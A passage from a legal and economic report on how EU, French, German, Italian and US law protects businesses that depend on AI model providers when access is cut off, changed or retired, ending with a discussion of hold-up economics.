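The platform need not give 30 days' notice if the law requires it to act sooner, if national law allows immediate termination for a compelling reason, or if the seller has repeatedly broken the terms. It must still explain its decision promptly, unless the law forbids this or the seller has repeatedly broken the terms. These exceptions would cover an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and typical cases of fraud or malware.

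Platforms must also run a free complaint system and answer each complaint individually, in plain language and within a reasonable time. Small platforms, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, are exempt. A platform may keep its decision in force while it considers a complaint. If it reverses the decision, it must reinstate the seller without undue delay and restore access to the seller's data. Platforms must also publish the number of complaints, the average time taken to handle them and the outcomes. The few known cases are not enough to tell how often AI providers close accounts by mistake, and similar figures from the providers would help.

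If the complaint fails, the seller can propose mediation. Platforms must name at least two independent mediators in their terms and pay a reasonable share of the cost. Either side may stop the mediation, and the seller may go to court at any time. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, must wait until the 45-day settlement period ends before starting arbitration.

The P2B Regulation mostly governs procedure. It does not require a platform to keep any seller, and the platform sets its own grounds for closing accounts. If its terms let it drop sellers that a competitor has bought, it could do so by giving 30 days' notice and an honest explanation. OpenAI gave Cursor about two and a half months' notice and published its reasons, which is more than the P2B Regulation would have required.

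### Compliance so far

The European Commission's *First preliminary review on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2023) found some early benefits, such as clearer contracts and better complaint handling, but also insufficient compliance. Mondaq's *Strengthening of the Enforcement of the P2B Regulation in Portugal* reports that the review found about 42.4% of platforms had low alignment with the rules and 44.1% had medium alignment, which leaves roughly one in seven with high alignment. Only a third of platforms' terms explained the main factors used to rank sellers.

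Authorities had received hardly any complaints by 2023, but the review also found that many sellers and platforms did not know the rules, so the low number may not mean that sellers were content. Enforcement is also weak by design. Member states must ensure that it is effective, but they need not set up an authority, open cases on their own initiative or impose fines. A seller may therefore have to sue a platform on which its income depends. Trade associations can sue instead, which helps sellers who fear retaliation.

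### The proposal to repeal the P2B Regulation

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) argues that two newer laws have largely overtaken the regulation. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain restrictions and handle complaints. The Digital Markets Act limits how "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission has designated, may treat the businesses that use them. Several companies also complained of duplicated obligations.

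The newer laws do not replace every earlier protection. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts somebody because their content is illegal or breaks its terms, but it does not require 30 days' notice before the platform closes an account or set a minimum notice period for changes to terms. The Digital Markets Act does not apply to smaller platforms, which can still have great power over a seller with no other route to customers. Commission officials acknowledge that the older and newer laws cover different restrictions, particularly for self-employed platform workers, and propose that the provisions other laws rely on stay in force until 2032.

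According to Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, legislators would also have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act before repealing the P2B Regulation, because the act borrows some of its definitions from the regulation.

The P2B Regulation was still in force in early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note from June, reports that member states had largely converged on the part of the package that concerns the regulation. Many complained that the Commission had not assessed the impact of the package as a whole. The Council, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October.

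The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own negotiating position. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the Parliament expects to do so in February 2027. The Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that, so they will miss the end-of-2026 target that EU heads of government set in March.

### A model API, an app store and a store for chatbots

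The P2B Regulation applies only to "online intermediation services". These are ordinary commercial online services that have a contract with the businesses using them and let those businesses offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of direct transactions between them. The businesses must be based in the EU and the consumers located there, but the provider may be anywhere. It cannot avoid the rules by choosing another country's law for its contract.

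A model API does not meet the definition in the P2B Regulation. The provider has a contract with the firm but does not introduce it to consumers. When the property firm sends a model the details of a house, the provider returns a description, and the firm finds its own customers. Those customers are also not consumers under the Regulation, because they are estate agents acting within their trade. The preamble separately excludes interfaces that merely connect hardware and applications.

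App stores clearly meet the definition, since the preamble lists them as an example. *Platform to Business Regulation*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, names Apple's and Google's app stores among the services covered. If a developer sells a phone app to consumers, Apple would therefore have to give reasons for removing the app and 30 days' notice before closing the account. However, if the app runs on another company's model and that company cuts off the developer, the app stays in the store but stops working, and the P2B Regulation does not help the developer.

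A store for custom chatbots, such as the one where OpenAI's users share GPTs, is a harder case. Builders offer their GPTs to the public through the store under OpenAI's terms, and many of the users are consumers. The P2B Regulation can apply even if a GPT is free, because it covers transactions without payment, and even if the store doesn't handle the transaction itself. A self-employed language teacher who publishes a practice GPT to attract pupils looks much like a business using a social media page, which the preamble also covers.

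OpenAI could answer that there is no direct transaction between the builder and the user. Any payment goes to OpenAI, and the user asks questions in OpenAI's product and gets answers from OpenAI's model. On this view, the builder contributes instructions to a service that OpenAI provides. The argument is stronger for a GPT that only answers questions than for one that sends users to the builder's website or takes bookings. People who build GPTs as a hobby would not qualify in either case, because a business user has to act in a commercial or professional capacity.

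The answer would make a large difference to the teacher, whose GPT OpenAI can remove without explanation under its own terms. A platform covered by the P2B Regulation must set out its grounds for removal in its terms and explain each removal. A term that failed to set out those grounds would be void. However, the rules on removal and closure concern decisions about a particular business, so if OpenAI closed the whole store, builders would have to argue that this was a change to the terms that required notice.

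The P2B Regulation treats the three services differently because it protects businesses' access to consumers. EU lawmakers had seen dependence mainly among businesses that relied on a platform to reach the public. A firm that uses a model API depends on the provider for a component of its product, which can be just as hard to replace as a platform.

### Leaving a cloud service under the Data Act

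Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. The right covers services that let customers use shared computing resources on demand over a network, from rented servers to finished software. A model API probably qualifies, since customers send requests to the provider's computers whenever they like and pay for what they use.

A customer who wants to switch gives notice, and the contract may not require more than two months. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, during which it must keep the service running, help the customer switch and let them export their data. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider may take up to seven months. It may charge only the direct costs of the move until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (Meyers and Bourreau,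 2025) supports the ban on fees for moving data out, but advises caution about new rules for AI companies in general. It also suggests an industry scheme that would let users take their usage history from one AI model to another.

The right to switch is useful to European customers of a provider such as OpenAI, whose standard business agreement gives them no general right to leave early. The Digital Omnibus would clarify that providers may charge a proportionate penalty when a customer leaves a fixed-term contract. It would also exempt older contracts for custom-made services or with small providers from most of the switching rules.

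Customers can export the data they put in and the results they got out, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. The property firm that spent eight months customising a model could take its training examples but probably not the trained model, so it would still have to repeat most of the work.

The switching rules do not protect a customer whom the provider drops, as Constantin noted about Cursor, so the provider need not keep the service running while that customer finds a replacement.

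Another part of the Data Act comes closer by making certain unfair terms unenforceable when one business imposes them on another. The Act presumes a term unfair if the term allows termination at unreasonably short notice. A court has to consider whether the customer could reasonably switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose, which are almost the same questions as in the test for economic dependence. But the protection applies only to terms about access to data and related obligations, so it may not cover a clause that ends access to a model. The customer must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed, and the property firm never tried.

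Small customers have good reason not to negotiate. The European Commission estimates that renegotiating one contract for a custom-made cloud service takes 105 hours and costs the provider about €10,000, mostly for lawyers' and technicians' time. If the customer's costs were similar, they would equal a third of what the property firm pays its AI provider in a year. Even if asking for a longer notice period cost a tenth as much, thousands of small firms would each pay to make the same request, and the provider could refuse them all. A legal minimum notice period would spare them that cost.

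According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package also includes standard clauses for cloud contracts. These clauses could make negotiation cheaper, but only if providers accept them.

### Banks and their exit plans

Financial firms in the EU have much stronger protection because their supervisors worry about supplier failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial businesses. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include certain terms, including minimum notice periods for termination.

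The requirements are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments. The financial firm needs a tested exit plan. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period long enough for the firm to switch suppliers or do the work itself. The supplier must also report any development that could seriously affect its ability to provide the service.

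DORA would probably cover a bank that used a model API to check loan applications. Anthropic's standard right to end a contract on 30 days' notice would be hard to reconcile with a transition period of, say, six months, so the bank would need a special agreement. A bank is better placed to get one than most customers, partly because it is large and partly because every other bank in the EU has to ask for the same thing. A provider that refused would lose the whole sector's important work.

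DORA gives less protection to an account that a bank could easily do without. If Belo had been a European payment company, its staff's Claude accounts might not have supported a critical function, since its payments apparently did not run on them. DORA would have entitled Belo to a stated notice period but perhaps not to a transition period.

A small supplier can end up worse off. Suppose the property firm sells its tool to a bank, which uses it to prepare mortgage documents and considers this an important function. The bank insists on six months of continued service after either side ends the contract, but the firm's AI provider can leave after 30 days. The firm may then be unable to supply about five months of the service it promised, so it has to keep a second provider ready or risk breaking its contract. A careful bank would discover the problem before signing, because banks must also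 decide whether suppliers may subcontract important functions, and on what conditions.

### Information about the model under the AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to give documentation to the firms that build on those models. The documentation must let these "downstream providers" understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations under the Act.

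The provider must keep up-to-date documentation that describes at least the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its release date, how to integrate it, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the data used to train it. Providers of free open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, but a customer who has downloaded an open-source model can keep using it.

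This information makes it a little easier to replace a model. If the property firm knows the maximum input size and output formats of three models, it can rule out an unsuitable one before testing. But the documentation is unlikely to mention that a new model sometimes leaves out the number of bedrooms, so the firm would still have to run its 300 test descriptions.

The required contents include a model's release date but not its retirement date. Adding a retirement date, or a minimum period of availability, would be a small change to an existing list. Anthropic already publishes tentative retirement dates. Adding either would help firms choose a model that will last, but providers could still bring the date forward unless the law also made it binding.

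A downstream provider that does not get the information it needs can complain to the European Commission, which can fine the provider of the model. The downstream provider cannot use this procedure to challenge the closure of its account or the retirement of a model.

### What a small firm using a model API has

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026 for a firm in the EU that has accepted a provider's standard terms and does not sell through an app store.

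| Rule | Notice | Stability | Appeal | What the small firm has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2B Regulation | 15 days for changed terms; 30 days before closing an account | None | Free complaint system and mediation | Nothing, because a model API is not a route to consumers |
| Data Act switching rules | None when the provider leaves | Service continues while a departing customer moves | None against a cut-off | Probably a right to leave on two months' notice and take its data |
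| DORA | Minimum periods written into contracts | Transition period for important functions | None | Nothing of its own; banks that buy from it may demand these terms |
| AI Act information duty | None | None | Complaint to the Commission about missing information | Documentation of the model, without a retirement date |

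## When a supplier cuts off a dependent firm: France, Germany, Italy and the United States

EU law gives a small firm little protection when its model provider drops it, but some national laws address this directly. France requires a business to give adequate notice before it ends an established commercial relationship, even if the contract lets it leave sooner. France, Germany and Italy also forbid a firm to abuse a weaker one that depends on it, even if the stronger firm does not dominate its market. In the United States, a supplier may generally stop selling to any customer it chooses.

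### The French notice rule

Under Article L. 442-1 of the French Commercial Code, a business may end an established commercial relationship for any reason, but it must give written notice long enough for the other side to adjust. Otherwise, it must pay for the harm that the insufficient notice causes. According to Morgan Lewis' *What to Know When Terminating Contracts Governed by French Law*, a French judge can find a contract's three-month notice period too short even if New York law governs the contract.

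*Dans quels cas réparer les préjudices résultant de la rupture brutale* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2024), a guide to the court's practice, treats a relationship as established if it has been long, substantial and stable enough for the other side reasonably to expect it to continue. The parties need no written contract, as Taylor Wessing (2025) notes in an account of three rulings the court made on 9 July 2025. A string of fixed-term contracts can qualify. Regular competitive tendering can rule out an established relationship, since a supplier that must repeatedly bid for the same work cannot count on keeping it. The rule does not protect lawyers, doctors or accountants in their dealings with clients, or cover banking transactions.

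A developer who has bought API access every month for two years would probably have an established relationship with the provider. CMS's *Rupture brutale et préavis applicable en transport routier* describes a case in which two road hauliers had worked for one customer for 14 and 23 months. They had only one-off orders, with no framework contract or exclusivity, but the court found their business regular enough to count as an established relationship.

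The rule also covers partial endings, such as withdrawing certain products, deliberately cutting orders by a large amount, or changing prices substantially to the other side's disadvantage. A provider that retires the model a customer's product runs on, while still selling others, has arguably ended part of the relationship. The provider's best defence may come from one of the July 2025 rulings, in which a supplier had told its distributor that it could not provide extra quantities for a time. The court did not consider this a substantial change, because supply had always varied with the seasons and the parties had agreed no minimum. By the same reasoning, a customer who has already been through two model retirements would struggle to argue that a third was a break from normal dealings.

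A business may end the relationship without notice if the other side seriously breaks the contract or if an event beyond its control, known as force majeure, prevents it from continuing. Force majeure would probably have excused Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 after the government order. A provider that closed an account over a mistaken suspicion, as Anthropic apparently did with Belo, would have a weaker excuse, because the customer must actually have broken the contract.

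### How French courts set the notice

French courts base the required notice on how long the firm being cut off needs to find another partner or redirect its business. They start from the length of the relationship, then consider factors such as how hard the partner is to replace, how much the firm has invested in the relationship, and whether it is economically dependent on the partner. Since 2019, a business that gives 18 months' notice cannot be liable for giving too little, so courts effectively cannot require more. Most relationships call for much less.

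The five examples in the table come from Taylor Wessing, CMS, an older collection of cases by Morgan Lewis (2013) and a 2023 judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for commercial disputes.

| Length of relationship | Circumstances | Notice the court considered adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 23 months | Two hauliers in a competitive market; the customer was a small part of their turnover | 1 month |
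| 18 months | Individual contractor who earned almost everything from one company | 3 months |
| 2 years | The work mattered a good deal to the contractor's accounts | 3 months |
| 3 years | 85% of the firm's business; the contract had provided for one month | 6 months |
| 14 years | Firm could not prove it was dependent | 15 months |

A high share of income does not guarantee a long notice period. The individual contractor in the second row got only three months because, apart from his age, he offered no evidence that he would have trouble finding an equivalent client. In February 2025, the Cour de cassation considered a firm that got 86.38% of its turnover from the partner that left. Lextenso's *Droit de la distribution et de la concurrence* (2025) reports that the court did not accept this figure alone as proof of economic dependence. The firm also had to show that it had no technically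 or economically equivalent alternative, but it had been free to take other customers and had not looked for them. The Ontario court in Thurston's case left open whether self-created dependence should count, and French judges have now decided that it should not.

The same ruling requires the supplier to state the exact date the relationship will end. The firm's partner had first announced only that it would put the work out to tender, and the notice period began only when a later letter gave the date. If the rule applied to Google's retirement of Gemini 2.5, the September 2026 announcement that the models would run "until further notice" would not have counted as notice. The period would have begun on 2 November, when Google set a date 29 days away.

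Notice must also be genuine, meaning the supplier must keep to the old terms until the notice period ends. A provider that gave six months' notice but doubled its price in the first month would probably not meet this condition.

### A supply relationship of nearly four years, ended on 76 days' notice

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years when it gave notice in August 2026. Both companies are American, and supply never stopped. Suppose instead that Cursor's maker had been French and French law applied, that the two had done business steadily, that neither had seriously broken the contract, and that OpenAI had stopped supply on the planned date.

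The four years would probably count despite Cursor's sale to SpaceX, though OpenAI might have argued that the sale made Cursor in effect a new customer. In one of the July 2025 cases, the new owner of a business later dropped a contractor. The contractor could not count its years working for the previous owner, because nothing proved that the new owner had meant to continue the old relationship. But that owner had taken over a business and so become a new customer, whereas SpaceX bought the company that held the contract, so the customer stayed the same.

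Morgan Lewis's summary of French cases gives a notice period of less than six months for relationships shorter than five years. OpenAI's 76 days would have been 16 days short if a court required three months, 46 days short if it required four, and 77 days short if it required five. Cursor already offered Claude, Gemini and Grok, which suggests a shorter period. A small firm that had spent those four years fine-tuning one provider's models would have a good argument for a longer one.

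OpenAI's announcement called 12 November a "proposed" shutoff date, and a French court could have doubted that this was definite enough to start the notice period. OpenAI also refused to supply new models in the meantime. If Cursor had always received each new model on release, that refusal could have counted as a substantial change to the old terms.

The Cour d'appel de Paris explains how to calculate damages in its companion guide, *Comment réparer les préjudices résultant de la rupture brutale* (2024). A judge takes the firm's average monthly margin from the relationship, usually over the previous two or three years, and multiplies it by the number of missing months of notice. The margin is the lost revenue minus the costs the firm no longer has to pay. The firm recovers only for the abruptness, since the supplier was entitled to leave. The court ignores what happened afterwards, so a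 firm that found a replacement sooner than expected does not get less.

Cursor has not published how much it earned from features that ran on OpenAI's models. If they brought in 5% of its $4 billion in annualised revenue, at a 25% margin, they would have earned Cursor about $50 million a year. A shortfall of 46 days would then be worth about $6.3 million, a small sum for a company that sold for $60 billion.

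The rule would make more difference to the property firm. It earns €900,000 a year and pays its provider €30,000, so if it has no other costs that vary with sales, its margin is €72,500 a month. Suppose the provider ended a four-year relationship on one month's notice and a court thought it should have given four. The firm could claim €217,500 for the three missing months, about seven times the most it could recover under the provider's contract. The claim arises from a statute, though the provider would no doubt argue that its contractual cap still applied. A stronger objection is that the firm could replace the model in three days. A judge who believed that would require much less notice, and the claim might disappear.

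Firms can also claim for equipment or other investments they made for the relationship, if they had no time to pay them off and cannot easily use them elsewhere. The Paris court repeated this in May 2025, according to Lextenso (2025). There is some risk of counting the same money twice, since the firm would have used its margin from the notice period to pay off the investment.

Damages may arrive too late to save a firm. In some cases, a French judge can use urgent proceedings to order the supplier to continue the relationship for a time. For a firm like Windsurf, which had less than a week to find new capacity, a few more weeks of supply would have been worth more than damages two years later.

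### Whether a French firm could use the rule against a foreign provider

French courts treat a claim over abrupt termination by a supplier outside the EU as a tort claim, meaning a claim for a civil wrong independent of the contract. A French company can therefore generally sue in France, where it suffers the loss (Morgan Lewis, *Sudden Termination of European and International Established Commercial Relations*, 2025).

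The position is less clear if the supplier is in another EU country, and European customers of OpenAI and Anthropic generally contract with Irish subsidiaries. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated such a claim as contractual, which could send a French customer to the courts of the country where the supplier provides the service. A 2020 ruling pointed towards tort when the judge does not need to interpret the contract. In April 2025 the Cour de cassation asked the EU court which rules on applicable law cover these claims. EAPIL's *French Cour de Cassation Asks CJEU Whether Granarolo Still Stands After Wikingerhof* (2025) reproduces the question, and the EU court does not appear to have answered by early December 2026. If the court treats these claims as contractual, a provider could more easily avoid the French rule by choosing another country's law in its terms.

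### Abuse of economic dependence in France

A separate French rule forbids a firm from exploiting a customer or supplier that depends on it economically, if doing so could affect competition. Unlike the notice rule, it can apply while the relationship continues, and the competition authority can impose fines.

The leading case concerns Apple's premium resellers, independent shops that sold mostly Apple products. One of them, eBizcuss, complained to the authority in 2012 and went bankrupt the same year, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Anticompetitive Agreements Within Apple’s Distribution Network*. In 2020 the authority fined Apple €1.1 billion for its treatment of the resellers and other practices. A court reduced the fine to €371.6 million in 2022, partly because it dropped a price-fixing charge. Digital Policy Alert's *Appeals court ruling reducing fine on Apple, Tech Data and Ingram Micro*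 lists the amounts.

The Cour de cassation (2026) rejected the last appeals on 13 May 2026. It considered how well known the supplier's brand was, the supplier's share of the market and of the reseller's turnover, and whether the reseller could find a technically and economically equivalent solution within a reasonable time. Apple accounted for 78% to 90% of the resellers' turnover. It argued that they could have turned to Samsung, which had the same 24.7% share of the market by value. The court disagreed because Samsung had no comparable network of specialist shops. The resellers would also have had to refit their premises and retrain their staff, and their contracts limited how they could sell rival products.

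The court held that having dependent resellers was not unlawful in itself, but that a firm in Apple's position must not impose terms that any rational business would refuse and that the weaker side accepts only because it is dependent. Apple had supplied the resellers less well than its own shops, which competed with them. Between 2008 and 2013, the resellers' share of sales of Apple products other than the iPhone fell from 13% to less than 6%.

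A firm that builds on a leading AI model could use much of this reasoning. Another model with a similar market share would not defeat its claim if switching would take too long or cost too much. The resellers also showed that they had not freely chosen to depend on Apple, because Apple had ended an earlier programme and they had no room to negotiate the new contract. A developer who picked one provider from several because its model wrote better code would find this harder to show.

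Proving an effect on competition is probably a greater obstacle for small firms. Apple's conduct weakened a whole group of shops across France, but the closure of one six-person company would rarely affect the market. A provider that treated all independent code editors worse than its own coding tool would be at greater legal risk.

### Relative market power in Germany

Germany's competition statute applies similar duties to firms with "relative market power". A firm has this power over another firm that has no sufficient and reasonable alternatives and cannot counterbalance the stronger firm's power. The stronger firm must not unfairly hinder the dependent one, or treat it differently from similar firms without good reason. The rule used to protect only small and medium-sized businesses, but since 2021 it has protected larger ones too.

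Germany's Federal Court of Justice developed the idea in 1975, in a case about the ski maker Rossignol. It held that a sports shop can depend on a famous brand because customers expect the shop to stock it, even if other makers sell good skis. The argument fits a code editor whose users expect it to offer Claude.

A 2015 judgment on Porsche comes closer to the position of a downstream business. The court found that a company specialising in modifying Porsche's sports cars depended on Porsche for original parts, because it had built its whole business around Porsche's products. Porsche could not simply refuse to sell it the parts it needed to modify customers' cars. Like a firm with a fine-tuned model, the company added its own work to somebody else's product and sold the result. But car parts are a well-defined product, and a judge who ordered a provider to keep supplying a model would have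 to decide which version, at what price and for how long.

The 2021 reform also lets a firm claim that it depends on data another company controls. Refusing access to that data, even when the firm offers fair payment, can amount to unfair hindrance. This probably does not cover a model's answers, which the provider produces on request, but it could help a firm recover records of its customers' use after a provider closed the firm's account.

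### Italy's presumption for digital platforms

Italy has banned the abuse of economic dependence since 1998. A firm is dependent if its partner can impose an excessive imbalance of rights and obligations on it, and judges consider whether the firm could really find a satisfactory alternative. The statute lists arbitrarily ending commercial relations as a possible abuse.

In 2022 Italy added a presumption that a firm using a digital platform's intermediation services is dependent on the platform if the platform plays a decisive role in reaching customers or suppliers. The platform can rebut this, but the weaker side no longer has to prove dependence, the hardest part of its case. In France, by contrast, proving the Apple resellers' dependence took detailed evidence about shop locations and refitting costs.

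Italy's competition authority soon applied the law to Meta. SIAE, which collects royalties for Italian songwriters and publishers, had been negotiating a new licence for its music on Facebook and Instagram. The talks failed in March 2023, and Meta removed SIAE's music from both services. In April the authority opened a case and ordered Meta to resume negotiations and give SIAE the information it needed to judge Meta's offer. It later closed the case after Meta made commitments about how it would negotiate, so it never made a final decision on whether Meta had abused SIAE's dependence.

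SIAE was selling to Meta, so Italy's law could also help an Italian contractor firm that depended on one AI company for orders. The presumption of dependence would help a firm that reached its customers through a chatbot store, if the store were important enough. It would probably not cover a model API, for the same reason that the P2B Regulation does not, so the property firm would have to prove its dependence.

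No court or authority in France, Germany or Italy appears to have used these rules against a company for withdrawing access to an AI model. The Italian authority came closest in December 2025, when it ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp's service for businesses. But there the AI companies were the ones about to lose access, and the authority relied on the ordinary ban on abuse of a dominant position.

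### The American freedom to refuse

American competition law starts from the opposite assumption, that a firm may normally choose with whom it does business, even if it has a monopoly. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm had complained that Verizon gave rival telephone companies poor service when they needed its network, to discourage customers from using them. The court rejected the claim for three reasons. Forcing a company to share what it has built could discourage it and its rivals from investing. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do poorly. And rivals that have to negotiate with each other may find it easier to collude.

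The main exception in case law comes from a dispute between two ski companies in Aspen, Colorado. The larger company stopped offering a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival, though the ticket had been profitable, and then refused to sell the rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company in 1985, but later said in *Trinko* that the case was at or near the limit of liability.

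Cursor could have pointed to a similar pattern, since OpenAI was about to give up a profitable customer that competed with its own coding tool. But Cursor would first have had to show that OpenAI had monopoly power or was likely to gain it, which would have been difficult while Anthropic and Google sold comparable models. OpenAI could also have cited its fear of distillation as a legitimate business reason.

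Some American statutes protect particular kinds of dependent firm. Since 1956, car dealers have been able to sue a manufacturer that ends their franchise in bad faith, and most states add rules of their own. A federal law of 1978 limits the reasons for which an oil company may end a petrol station's franchise and generally requires 90 days' notice. In Wisconsin, a supplier in any industry needs good cause to end a dealership, and must give the dealer 90 days' notice and, in most cases, 60 days to fix the problem.

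Legislators passed these laws because dealers invest in showrooms and forecourts that are worth little without the brand, which leaves them open to hold-up. Wisconsin's courts look for a "community of interest" between dealer and supplier, considering how much of the dealer's revenue comes from the supplier and how much of its investment it could not recover. Similar questions identify economic dependence on a model provider. But a dealer must also sell the supplier's goods or services, or use its trade name. A Wisconsin company that resold access to a provider's models might qualify. The property firm probably would not, because it sells its own product and uses the model as a component.

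### PeopleBrowsr v. Twitter

An American firm can still sometimes delay a cutoff by suing. PeopleBrowsr, a San Francisco company that analysed social media for businesses, depended on Twitter's "Firehose", a feed of every public post. It had used the feed since 2008 and paid more than $1 million a year for it. In 2012 Twitter used a contract clause that let it leave without giving a reason, and planned to cut PeopleBrowsr off on 30 November. Twitter wanted such firms to buy data from a few approved resellers.

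PeopleBrowsr sued in a California state court. It argued that Twitter had encouraged companies to build on its data by promising to stay open, and that the cut-off was unfair competition. Two days before the deadline, a judge ordered Twitter to keep the feed running for the time being. Twitter moved the case to a federal court, which sent it back to the state court in March 2013. The companies settled the following month. The settlement let PeopleBrowsr keep the feed until the end of 2013, after which it would have to buy the data from a reseller.

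The lawsuit gave PeopleBrowsr thirteen more months, longer than the notice a French court would normally require after a relationship of about four years. But no court ruled that Twitter owed it notice. The temporary order only preserved the existing position while the court considered the dispute, and such orders depend heavily on how the judge sees the harm to each side. PeopleBrowsr also had a reseller to move to. AI providers' current contracts would often send the main dispute to arbitration, though a customer may still be able to ask a court for an urgent order.

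### What competition authorities and scholars have found about AI supply

Competition authorities have paid more attention to AI developers' dependence on cloud companies than to other firms' dependence on AI developers. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

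Meyers and Bourreau found that some authorities had become less worried about competition among AI developers because several barriers to entry had turned out lower than they had feared. But their paper identifies one growing risk, that smaller developers rely increasingly on a few large models, and suggests that authorities may need to look into it. The paper does not examine in detail the firms that use AI in their own applications. Meyers and Bourreau advise authorities to intervene only against specific, well-documented problems.

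Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, two competition law scholars, are more worried about delay. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, they report that many officials have admitted to them that their agencies missed the changes that let a few companies dominate digital markets. They argue that keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it later. They describe a competitive AI industry as one in which each layer of the supply chain has several rivals and no company operates in more than one layer. OpenAI and Anthropic already operate in more than one, since they sell coding tools as well as models.

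If AI markets stay as competitive as Meyers and Bourreau found them, most firms will be able to replace their provider, so few would meet the French or German test for dependence. If Stucke and Ezrachi's fears prove right, the dependence rules would be useful early, because firms can invoke them before any provider becomes dominant. The Wolters Kluwer article expresses the hope that the French authorities will use their rule again, since digital ecosystems tend to create this kind of dependence.

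These rules may change. EU law lets member states restrict a firm's unilateral conduct more strictly than EU competition law does, which allows France, Germany and Italy to protect dependent firms. MLex's *French Apple ruling highlights debate over abuse of economic dependency rule* calls the French rule "rarely used" and reports that some European regulators have raised the matter with the European Commission. The Apple case shows why few firms rely on the rule, since the final judgment came fourteen years after the complaint, and the company that complained had been bankrupt for almost that long.

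## Arguments for and against a duty to those who depend

French law requires a supplier to give a dependent firm time to adjust, while American law generally lets the supplier stop selling. They reflect different views of who should bear the cost when a relationship ends. Network Law Review's *The Law and Economics of Superior Bargaining Power* (2026) describes how rules on economic dependence, first written for traditional trade, are increasingly becoming tools for digital markets, though their scope remains uncertain. How far they should extend to AI providers depends on which arguments for a duty withstand the objections.

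### Hold-up

The economic argument for a duty runs as follows:

1. A firm that builds on a supplier's product may have to make investments that are worth much less with any other supplier.
2. Once it has made them, the supplier can worsen the terms by almost as much as the firm would lose by leaving.
3. Contracts cannot rule out every way of doing this, and firms that foresee the danger invest too little or waste money protecting themselves.

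Conclusion: the law should limit how abruptly a supplier can end or change the relationship.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the danger with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The printer spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 a day paying off its purchase, and so just breaks even. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500. The printer then loses almost $2,000 a day but has no better option. Klein and colleagues call this $2,000 an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the part of an asset's earnings that one customer can take without the owner switching to another customer.

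The printer can threaten the publisher too, because a newspaper that misses a day's edition loses a lot of money. Klein and colleagues think this explains why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

Neither side needs a monopoly to do this. Many printers could have competed for the contract, but only one has a press on site afterwards. Likewise, a firm can choose among several AI providers, customise one provider's model, and depend on that provider a year later.

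The property firm has a margin of €72,500 a month. Suppose that eight months of customising cost €8,000 a month, that the firm earns nothing while its product is down, and that all its customers return afterwards. The table shows the most the firm would pay to avoid losing the provider.

| Version of the firm | Provider gives enough notice to rebuild | Provider cuts access at once |
|---|---|---|
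| Sends instructions to a standard model; three days to move | €4,000 | About €11,200 |
| Customised a model it cannot take away; eight months to move | €64,000 | €644,000 |

If the second firm gets notice, it can keep selling while it rebuilds, which removes about nine-tenths of its exposure. The remaining €64,000 is the cost of repeating the work. In practice, a provider could not extract close to €644,000 from a firm with two months' cash, but it could put that firm out of business.

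In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) separates the two versions in the same way. Simple market contracts usually work well when investments are generic, meaning they keep their value with another partner. These contracts work badly when investments are specific to one partner and something unexpected happens, because people cannot foresee enough to write a complete contract.

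It can be hard to tell how much of an investment is specific to one provider. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites a report that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune a model for its legal assistant. The company could presumably use those questions to train another provider's model. A firm that invested mostly in data is therefore less exposed than its total investment suggests.

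An obvious objection is that a provider that exploited one customer would frighten off the others. Klein and colleagues observe that businesses rely on this deterrent far more than on lawsuits. In their account, customers pay a trusted supplier somewhat more than its costs, and the supplier behaves well as long as the future profit is worth more than what it would gain by cheating once. Published prices also help, because a provider that charges everyone the same cannot raise the price for its trapped customers without losing the ones who can leave in three days.

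Both protections are weakest for firms with customised models. Providers price fine-tuned models separately, so they can raise that price without raising others. A provider that is closing its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is, also has little future business there to protect, though it still has a wider reputation. Customers may also not recognise bad behaviour. Klein and colleagues point out that a printing firm can invent breakdowns to justify a higher price. Similarly, an AI provider can cite a shortage of computing capacity, which its customers cannot check.

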